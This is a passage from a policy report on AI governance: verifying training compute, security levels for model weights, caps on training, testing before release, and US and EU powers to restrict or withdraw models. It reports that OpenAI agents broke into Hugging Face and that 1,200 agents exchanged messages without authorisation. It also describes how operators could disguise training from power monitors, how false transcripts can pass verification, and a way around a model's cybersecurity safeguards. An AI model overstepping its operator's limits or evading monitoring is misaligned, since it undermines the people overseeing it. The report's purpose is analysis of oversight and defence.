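2. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, built-in software pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip records a hash of the copy, which is a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The developer stores the copy itself.
3. For each training run, the developer keeps a transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.
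4. The inspector picks chips at random from the registry and examines them on site or at a neutral location. This includes checking the serial number, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the developer identifies the run that produced those weights. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, the inspector re-runs randomly chosen segments of the run, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.
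6. If the transcript holds up, programs on the same cluster check it against the rules, for instance by adding up the compute or testing the finished model.

A model's weights are good evidence of how it was trained because the training data and settings almost completely determine them. To hide a forbidden training run, a developer would have to invent a permitted one that produced the same weights.

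Re-running a few segments is much cheaper than repeating the whole run. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss all of them is:

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one false segment, however long the run was. For a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 10,000 segments, those checks would take 3% of the original compute, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about three months at 40% utilisation. With 100,000 shorter segments, the same number of checks would take nine days, but the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints, each at least 1 terabyte for the 500-billion-parameter model used earlier.

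The formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. It may not, because AI chips don't repeat a long computation exactly, so the inspector has to accept small differences. Jia and colleagues published an earlier version of the test in 2021, and researchers have since produced false transcripts that pass it. If re-running a false segment exposes it only half the time, the chance that the inspector in the example misses every false segment rises from 5% to 22%.

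Shavit concedes that nobody has a provably secure version of the test. As one defence, he suggests that the developer register hashes of the data and settings before the run, when it can't yet know what the snapshots will contain. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the training data during the run. The difficulty matters more now that pre-training no longer takes nearly all the compute.

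The inspector also has to examine enough chips to find a snapshot from a forbidden run. Shavit calculates that, at a company with 100,000 H100s, the inspector must examine 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end, if the threshold is about 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, about 60 chips a year are enough, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. Both figures assume the run reaches at least twice the threshold, so a company that goes only slightly over might escape detection.

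Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could look for runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so staffing the scheme is feasible if the chips can produce the evidence. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Some owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to distinguish it from AI work. He would exempt some chips from logging until researchers find one, so inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

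### Detecting training from electricity use

A power meter doesn't rely on chips to report their own activity accurately. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect a large training run. During such a run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power draw also varies when chips are answering customers' requests, but without a steady rhythm, because the requests arrive and finish at different times.

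The rhythm of a training run drifts as chips slow down or the temperature changes, so looking for one fixed frequency is not enough. The researchers adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a drifting signal. They tested it on simulated five-minute power readings from a data centre. The site's main job was a training run in half of the readings and answering customers in the other half. Several small training jobs ran in the background in both cases.

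When the operator did not try to hide its training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them, with false alarms in 1% of the readings that contained no training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers also combined each day's readings into one verdict, which had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

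When the simulated operator tried to hide, up to 73% of the five-minute readings escaped detection. Over a day, the combined test still caught at least 87% of the runs. Nearly all of the rest would have escaped even with longer monitoring. In small experiments, hiding also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%, so a model that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would take between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^26. Most companies would find that too expensive, but a government might accept it for a military model. The increase could be quite different for a frontier model, since the experiments used a model with 30 million parameters and a single chip.

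The detection results still need to be confirmed at a real site. The simulated training follows published descriptions of data centre power, but the researchers devised the simulated customer traffic and have not compared it with real readings. The method also detects a rhythm regardless of its cause. Other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger it, so an alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

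Tests on real hardware have so far taken measurements much closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), cited by Kimpson and colleagues, put a fast probe on a GPU's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own sensors and reached 98.2%, but accuracy fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised workloads. Measuring how much training took place is a separate problem from recognising it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, from measurements on NVIDIA's older A100 chips, that power readings alone set only a weak limit on the total.

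### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A developer that trains a model in secret usually still wants to get data out of the data centre afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording all traffic on the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world.

A device on each connection would calculate a hash of every piece of data and send the hash to the inspector, while the developer stored the data. Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random. The developer would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would repeat the declared job. For example, if the developer claims that a file was an approved model's answer to a customer, the computers would give that model the customer's question. If the model doesn't produce the same answer, the claim is false.

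The sampling formula applies here too. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how much traffic the site handles.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without doing any computing, let the developer see everything the inspector receives and confirm that it contains only hashes. When the device needs random numbers, both sides help generate them so that neither can choose the result. The device also standardises traffic details, such as timing, that could otherwise carry hidden messages.

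The recordings make it harder to take a model or its outputs out of the site unnoticed. They don't stop anyone from training a model inside it, so they would complement a power meter. The inspector still needs to watch the building for unrecorded cables and transmitters, and the developer has to store an enormous amount of data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but not yet a working device, though they expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

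### Which checks are ready

Ansari rated the readiness of twenty hardware-related measures in April 2026. The table compares some of those ratings with the tests so far.

| Measure | Ansari's rating | Tests or use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Ready | Long used for nuclear sites |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Ready | In daily use for billing |
| Recognising training from usage data | Ready if the owner cooperates, otherwise near | 95% accuracy on real computing jobs |
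| Site power meters | Ready for rough detection, near for identifying AI | Training detection only simulated at site level |
| Proof that a declared training run took place | Needs research | False transcripts have passed an early version |
| Confidential computing for frontier training | Needs research | Pilot for safety tests, not for frontier training |
| Secure counting of operations on the chip | Needs research | Ordinary counters exist, but no secure prototype |
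| Remote off-switches in chips | Needs research | Designs only |
| Joint approval of large runs by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

The measures at the top could already support a national law. A regulator can compare a developer's declarations with its cloud provider's bills, visit the site and question the staff, and a company that lies risks prosecution. Rival governments can't rely on each other's courts, so they have a greater need for the measures that still require research.

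The H100 chip already has counters for its operations, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Security circuits can fit in little space, since one proposed design would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip and use less than 1% of the H100's area. The hard part is making such circuits withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

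Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If they had started in April 2026, the features would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives shorter estimates for the two main parts of Shavit's scheme: one to five years for logging weights on chips and one to three years for proving transcripts.

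These timelines would be even longer if the chips had to be tamper-proof. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave visible traces, the standard nuclear inspectors use. With random inspections, this would make altering thousands of chips risky, even if altering one were easy.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

Developers and governments have good reason to resist all of these checks, because an inspector might steal the information being checked. A transcript contains the model's weights, training data and training methods. Someone could also build a meter or network tap that secretly spies on or sabotages the data centre. Locations are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

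An inspector can hold hashes for years without learning what data they stand for, but at some point someone has to look at the data itself. This happens in the trusted cluster. The inspector supplies and secures the machines, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the room they sit in, which has no outside connection, and checks everything that leaves. Only a short result comes out, such as "pass" or "fail". If each result could carry at most one kilobyte, an inspector would need a billion of them to smuggle out 1 terabyte of weights. But a kilobyte is enough to describe a valuable training method, so the developer would also want to control what the results may contain.

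Confidential computing could do the same job inside the chip, by running a test program that both sides have agreed on. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, running safety tests confidentially. Ansari, citing a 2024 study, notes that the technology did not yet work for jobs spread over many GPUs, such as frontier training. For meters and taps, Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs and take random samples apart to look for additions.

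The two sides also have to agree on who may see the tests. A developer that can read the inspector's questions in advance can prepare a model to pass, while one that can't has to worry that the questions are designed to extract secrets. Limiting the result to "pass" or "fail" eases that worry. But if a model fails and one government accuses another of cheating, it has to convince its allies, and a one-word result from a sealed room is unlikely to persuade them.

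## Security standards for models and the sites that hold them

Criminals, rival companies, foreign spies and disgruntled employees may want to steal a model's weights, and a thief who gets them escapes most of the rules described so far. The weights of the 500-billion-parameter model used earlier take up about 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of sixteen H100s. At $40,000 a chip, that hardware would cost $640,000, and sixteen chips are far too few for a compute threshold or an electricity rule to cover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights could also remove the developer's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

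The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024, but both leaks seem to have come from people with authorised access. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because victims may not notice a skilled theft or may keep it secret.

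### Weights, sites and models that act from inside

To protect a model's weights, a developer has to control every copy of them and every program that can read them. Protecting the site means guarding the building, searching it for hidden devices, and checking the hardware that suppliers deliver. If the developer rents its cluster, the cloud company does most of this work.

Containment limits what a running model can reach. This matters because a model can do damage even if its weights stay where they are, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Three US agencies responded with ten voluntary practices in a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that break its operator's limits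 without instructions from anyone. If a hacker tricks the agent into taking those actions, the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

Under these practices, a developer lets agents connect only to approved addresses, through a gateway it monitors. It blocks unplanned communication between agents, a measure that might have hindered the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in July. It also watches for agents copying model weights or running models unmonitored. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the developer's leaders should be satisfied with a risk assessment before a training run starts or resumes.

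Others can acquire a model's abilities without stealing its weights. A competitor can train its own model on the answers the original gives through a publicly available service. Staff can also memorize training methods and take them to another company. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can convey some of these methods, and proposes a separate set of security levels for them.

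### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), sets out the most widely used security scale. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The report defines five security levels (SL) according to the kind of attacker each should stop, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

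| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
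| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

A security level describes a result, and a company can adopt every suggested measure and still fall short if it leaves one forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would stop 75% of attempts, four would stop 94% and eight would stop 99.6%. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently, and a corrupt administrator may be able to get through several at once.

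The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about twelve days to copy 1 terabyte, while the site could still send users about 250,000 tokens a second. The thief could hide pieces of the weights in the answers sent to users, so *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the answers really came from the model. A covert theft would then take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outgoing data would barely affect legitimate use, while others considered them both ineffective and very disruptive.

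### From benchmarks to standards

In August 2026 RAND developed SL3 into a complete standard, which it had not intended its 2024 benchmarks to be. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from NIST's general security catalogue. RAND expects that a developer could introduce them within six to twelve months.

Work on SL5 is at an earlier stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in "enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. They would test and sign all code before it ran there, and require two people to approve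 critical operations. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft contains no measures specifically for a misaligned model, although many of its defences against spies would also restrict one.

Each enclave has to be in a single facility with a tight limit on outgoing data. This would rule out the two-site training run described earlier, in which each site sends the other 1 terabyte every 16 seconds. At 1 megabyte per second, one exchange would take twelve days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative in which couriers carry encrypted drives between the sites once a day. The sites would then train separately for about 5,400 steps at a time, far more than the hundreds of steps in the DiLoCo experiments. If the courier method doesn't work, SL5 would push large runs back into single sites, which inspectors could find more easily.

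RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can now build an SL5 site with existing technology, but only to run finished models. Such a site would have fixed software, few connections and restricted access, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency services. It would not suit a research laboratory that changes its code every day.

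The level that today's developers meet is much less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers promise to protect weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Anthropic claimed roughly this protection for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. In her talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, which would fail SL2. No developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its level.

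### What the law requires

The framework that California's SB 53 requires must cover how a developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify which attackers the protection must stop, so a developer that described only SL1 measures could comply.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the sites that hold them. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under its security chapter, each signatory must state which attackers it aims to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to SL3. The chapter also lists measures, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them, but signatories may use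 others that achieve the same aims. Meta declined to sign, so it must show another way that its security is adequate.

The United States has no binding federal standard for protecting model weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres. NIST's first result is a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in which Guo and Tomlinson (2026) acknowledge that established standards are lacking. The draft covers computers, storage and networks, but leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to other work. At a NIST (2026) workshop in July, speakers presented RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft.

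| Text | Binding | Attacker the security must stop |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | None named |
| EU AI Act | Yes | None named, but security must be "adequate" |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign | Chosen by the company, with a minimum |
| NIST data centre draft | No | None set |
| US practices on AI agents | No | Not applicable, since they concern the AI's own actions |
| European ETSI specification | No | None set |

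A specification from ETSI, a European standards body, prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts and calls for separation between customers who share a chip, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). An authority could test these requirements more easily than a promise to stop criminal syndicates, but a bribed employee could still steal model weights from a site that met them.

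### Imposing a standard without a new statute

Government purchasing is the best-established way to make a security standard binding. Federal contractors already have to follow NIST's general security catalogue, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, even though NIST wrote it as guidance. A final version of the data centre draft could become binding in the same way. But a developer could build one secure site for its government customers and keep the same weights on an ordinary cluster for everyone else, so the contract would have to cover every copy of the weights to protect the model.

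Officials could use export controls to impose security standards abroad. Under the January 2026 licence rule for chips, exporters are already asked to describe the physical security of the buyer's site, and officials could instead require the site to meet SL3. That would be harder to enforce than a limit on chip performance, because someone would have to keep inspecting the site.

A government that leases out land can put security terms in the lease. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure included security requirements for companies building data centres on federal land, but President Trump revoked it that July. Control over access to the grid gives a state similar leverage, as the Texas audit showed. Texas did not use that leverage to protect model weights, and a grid operator has little expertise in protecting them.

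Developers and cloud providers can set security standards by contract, without government involvement. A developer can demand inspections and background checks from its provider, and the provider can refuse customers with weak login security. But each side will mainly protect itself against its own losses, and much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on outsiders. Liability could give both sides more reason to prevent that harm. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, courts and regulators may use NIST's nonbinding guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

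### What high security costs

Security slows research because staff have to wait for approvals and can't freely copy or inspect a model. RAND's experts agreed broadly on the lower security levels, but the measures that would reduce productivity most were the most controversial. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better software could ease the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run experiments on the weights without being able to copy them.

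Responding to a suspected intrusion is expensive too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that lost computing time complicates the decision to isolate a system. At $2 per H100-hour, stopping a cluster of 29,000 chips for one day wastes about $1.4 million. A company may therefore be tempted to keep a suspicious machine running, especially if most alarms are false.

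Under the SL5 draft, people with the highest access would face interviews, close monitoring and restrictions that continue after they leave the company. These measures could discourage whistleblowers, whom inspectors may depend on. Outside evaluators also need wide access, and each additional person with access gives spies another possible way in. A developer could give evaluators the same restricted tools as its own researchers and a protected way to report what they find.

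Large companies can spread these costs over more revenue. If SL3 cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a $5 billion annual research budget, but 20% of a $50 million one. A small developer could rent a secure site instead of building one, though it would then depend on a large cloud company.

Secrecy also conflicts with open release, since a developer that publishes its weights can no longer keep the model from anyone by guarding its own copies. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that the provider also can no longer enforce its safeguards on everyone who has the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The EU Code accounts for this by exempting any model less capable than one that people can already download. A strict security law would have to specify whether a developer may publish a model it would otherwise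 have to guard, because publication makes the weights available to anyone who might have stolen them.

### If a leading state can still get in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. If so, it is fair to ask why developers should accept the cost of meeting security standards.

The usual argument that good security makes theft more expensive is less persuasive against the most capable states because, as RAND points out, a state that has already built its hacking tools pays little to use them again. Such a state can also keep trying. If each of four layers of security stopped half of the attacks that reached it, together they would stop 94% of single attempts, but ten independent attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once.

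The argument for SL3 is much stronger when the attacker is not a leading intelligence agency. Many more groups can defeat SL2 than SL4, and a criminal group is more likely than a state to sell or publish what it steals. SL3 would therefore prevent some of the most damaging leaks even if it never stopped a leading intelligence agency.

Delaying a theft is also valuable. If open-weight models stay three to six months behind the leading ones, as DeepSeek judges its own to be, a thief who needs six months to copy a model may end up with little more than anyone can download by then. For the same reason, security protects a developer's lead only until an open-weight model catches up.

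Attackers are improving as well. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources, and he proposes a national effort to reach SL5. He also led RAND's 2024 work, so his paper is not independent support for RAND's scale of security levels. If he is right, measures that stop a criminal group today may fail against the same group in a year. A legal standard would then have to specify which attackers the measures must stop and let regulators update the list of measures, since a fixed list would soon protect against less than legislators intended.

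## Restrictions on training, deployment and use

Perfect security against theft would not stop a developer from causing harm with its own model. To prevent such harm, an authority can cap the size of training runs, require tests before release, limit how the developer uses the model internally, restrict who else may use it, or order the developer to withdraw it. The earlier a restriction applies, the more it depends on compute, because a model cannot be tested before it exists.

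### Caps on training compute

A cap prohibits any training run above a stated number of FLOP, while a licensing rule allows such a run only with the government's permission. No country appears to have either. The EU requires developers to give notice of a large run but not to wait for approval. The California Legislature's vetoed bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, came closer to a condition on training. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely before they began training it.

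Compute does almost all the work in a cap. It defines the prohibited run, the chip-hours provide evidence of a violation, and a cloud provider can stop the run by cutting off the chips. But a cap doesn't limit how much developers achieve with the compute they are still allowed. With *g* again as the factor by which efficiency improves each year:

equivalent compute after *t* years = cap × *g*^*t*

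If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so with the efficiency gains, equivalent compute grows about 13-fold a year without a cap. It would increase a hundredfold in about 1.8 years without a cap and in 4.2 years with a fixed one. The cap would slow progress by more than half but not stop it. To stop it, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. After four years, the cap would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size costs less than $2 million on rented H100s.

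These figures assume that the cap has no effect on efficiency. The cap could slow efficiency gains, because some methods show their benefits only in large runs, or speed them up if developers use their idle chips for experiments. Developers could also put more compute into inference, which a cap on training would not count. Ansari argues that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts.

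A national cap also leaves foreign developers free to continue, so some researchers propose a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early development of superhuman AI, published a draft in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a group of states that cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the computation used to train DeepSeek's largest model. The treaty would also address the problem of better algorithms directly by banning some AI research. But inspectors can find a large cluster much more easily than a small team working on a new training method.

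The low cap also makes inspection harder, because about 290 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and the verification methods described earlier work best on jobs that use thousands of chips. A higher cap would be easier to enforce but would allow more dangerous models.

### Calls to slow the pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow development. He feared that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Several industry leaders endorsed his appeal, while President Trump called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", Jefferson Public Radio reports.

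Turning the appeal into a rule is harder. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in October that the company was still working out whether and how to turn its ideas on pacing into policy language. In the same statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he added that Anthropic would study how a government could adjust the whole industry's pace when the risks warrant it. One option is a cap that rises on a schedule. If the largest permitted training run doubled every year, equivalent compute would still grow sixfold a year, compared with about 13-fold without a cap.

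A company that voluntarily slows AI development alone may lose customers, and competitors that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Both risks give a cautious developer reason to want the government to set the pace.

Courts might also impose limits. Eight states that are suing OpenAI want a judge to halt further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to the newsletter thezvi. They also want to stop the company from creating self-improving models until it can ensure that such models share human values. Their request, as the newsletter describes it, has no compute threshold, so the judge would have to decide which models count as advanced.

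### Tests before release

A government that doesn't limit training can still insist on examining finished models before they are released, and can use compute to select which ones to examine. Federal testing is currently voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release.

Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and the software needed to run it. According to King & Spalding, the NSA could offer guidance on the dangers it found, but could not block the release or order changes. The bill does not specify what happens if the tests take longer than the 21 days it allows. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, about what Anthropic spends on compute every 80 seconds.

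The bill would cover models that can perform dangerous tasks well, or could do so after modification. A board at NIST would develop the tests used to determine this. The law could therefore apply to an efficient model trained below every compute threshold, but only if someone had tested it first.

An older U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it in 2025. The tests would look for dangers including loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior", Biometric Update reports. The bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so a developer could use a model internally for months without deploying it in this sense.

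### Internal use

The Hugging Face intrusion mainly involved an internal research model, which a rule that starts at release would not yet have covered. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a provider cannot escape them by keeping such a model to itself. But Ansari notes that the practical details of these duties remain undeveloped for models running inside a company.

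California may limit the internal use of AI to develop other AI. According to UA.News, the state review described earlier is titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* and dated 16 November. Governor Newsom presented it two days later. Random Length News reports that the review's proposal would let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as allowing government limits on the use of AI to design AI.

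The choice of definition could determine whom the cap affects. A developer might avoid the cap under the narrow definition by having an employee approve each new training run, while the broad definition could extend the cap to any engineer who uses an AI coding tool.

If the state expressed the limit in FLOP, the number would have to be far lower than today's training thresholds. Suppose 10,000 AI agents do research continuously, each writing 100 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion parameters. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, they use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, or 6% of a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP. About 500 H100s could run them at 40% utilisation.

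The experiments that these agents design could take far more compute, but they would be easier to control because each one runs as a job on the developer's cluster, and the logs show which account started it. A state could limit how much compute the agents may use for experiments without human approval. An auditor would then have to check whether the approver reviewed the experiments or just clicked "approve".

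### Limits on who may use a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group of users. The order applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

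Anthropic cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models remained available.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to publish a rule or hold a hearing first. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited the agency's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of a section on military-intelligence users.

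The legal basis is uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt, because the user receives only the reply, not the model's weights. BIS's former advice that export law did not cover rented computing capacity adds to the doubt.

The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic (2026) maintains that the technique only unlocked routine defensive work, and that weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that conclusion. It also said in June that the government had not given it detailed written support for the government's position.

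The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with it to train a new filter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, called them "extraordinarily strong". Some American operators of critical infrastructure were allowed to use Mythos 5 again before the controls were lifted. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

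CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement between the company and the department. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Other developers can learn little from that phrase about which safeguards would satisfy the government next time.

The order named two models and was not triggered by compute. It worked because Anthropic had kept the weights private and could switch off access. Such an order could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

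### Limits on individual queries

Anthropic's new filter screens each request at inference. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the older Opus 4.8. The company admits that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Filters unavoidably block some harmless requests, and because malicious requests are rare, the harmless ones can far outnumber the malicious ones caught. Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one it caught. A provider can send flagged requests to a person or a second filter, but that adds expense and delay.

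Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that large providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. The readiness of these fifteen assumes a cooperative provider and a user with limited skills. None of the twenty would be adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove the restrictions built into it, though a platform can still close that person's account.

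The training thresholds that Ansari reviewed place no duties on inference. A law could also set a threshold for inference, such as a daily limit on each customer's compute. However, a customer could avoid the limit by splitting work between accounts, and it would not apply to anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

### Withdrawal in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. If the documents aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Evaluators can request access to the model through its programming interface, or to its source code.

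The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

No fine or withdrawal under these powers appears to be public as of early December 2026. The law lets the Commission hold talks with a provider before requiring any measures. This gradual procedure protects companies better than the American letter did, but it may be slow in an emergency. The 10^25 FLOP threshold helps the Commission decide which models to watch, and the Commission can also designate a smaller, efficient model that turns out to be dangerous.

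### Federal bills that could stop a model

Several proposals in Congress would replace improvised measures like the June letter with a regular procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or HR 9925, would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

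The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It lasts up to 45 days, during which courts can review it only if the developer raises a constitutional claim. The developer can ask for a hearing at the department, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The June suspension lasted 19 days, so under this procedure it could have ended before a court reviewed it.

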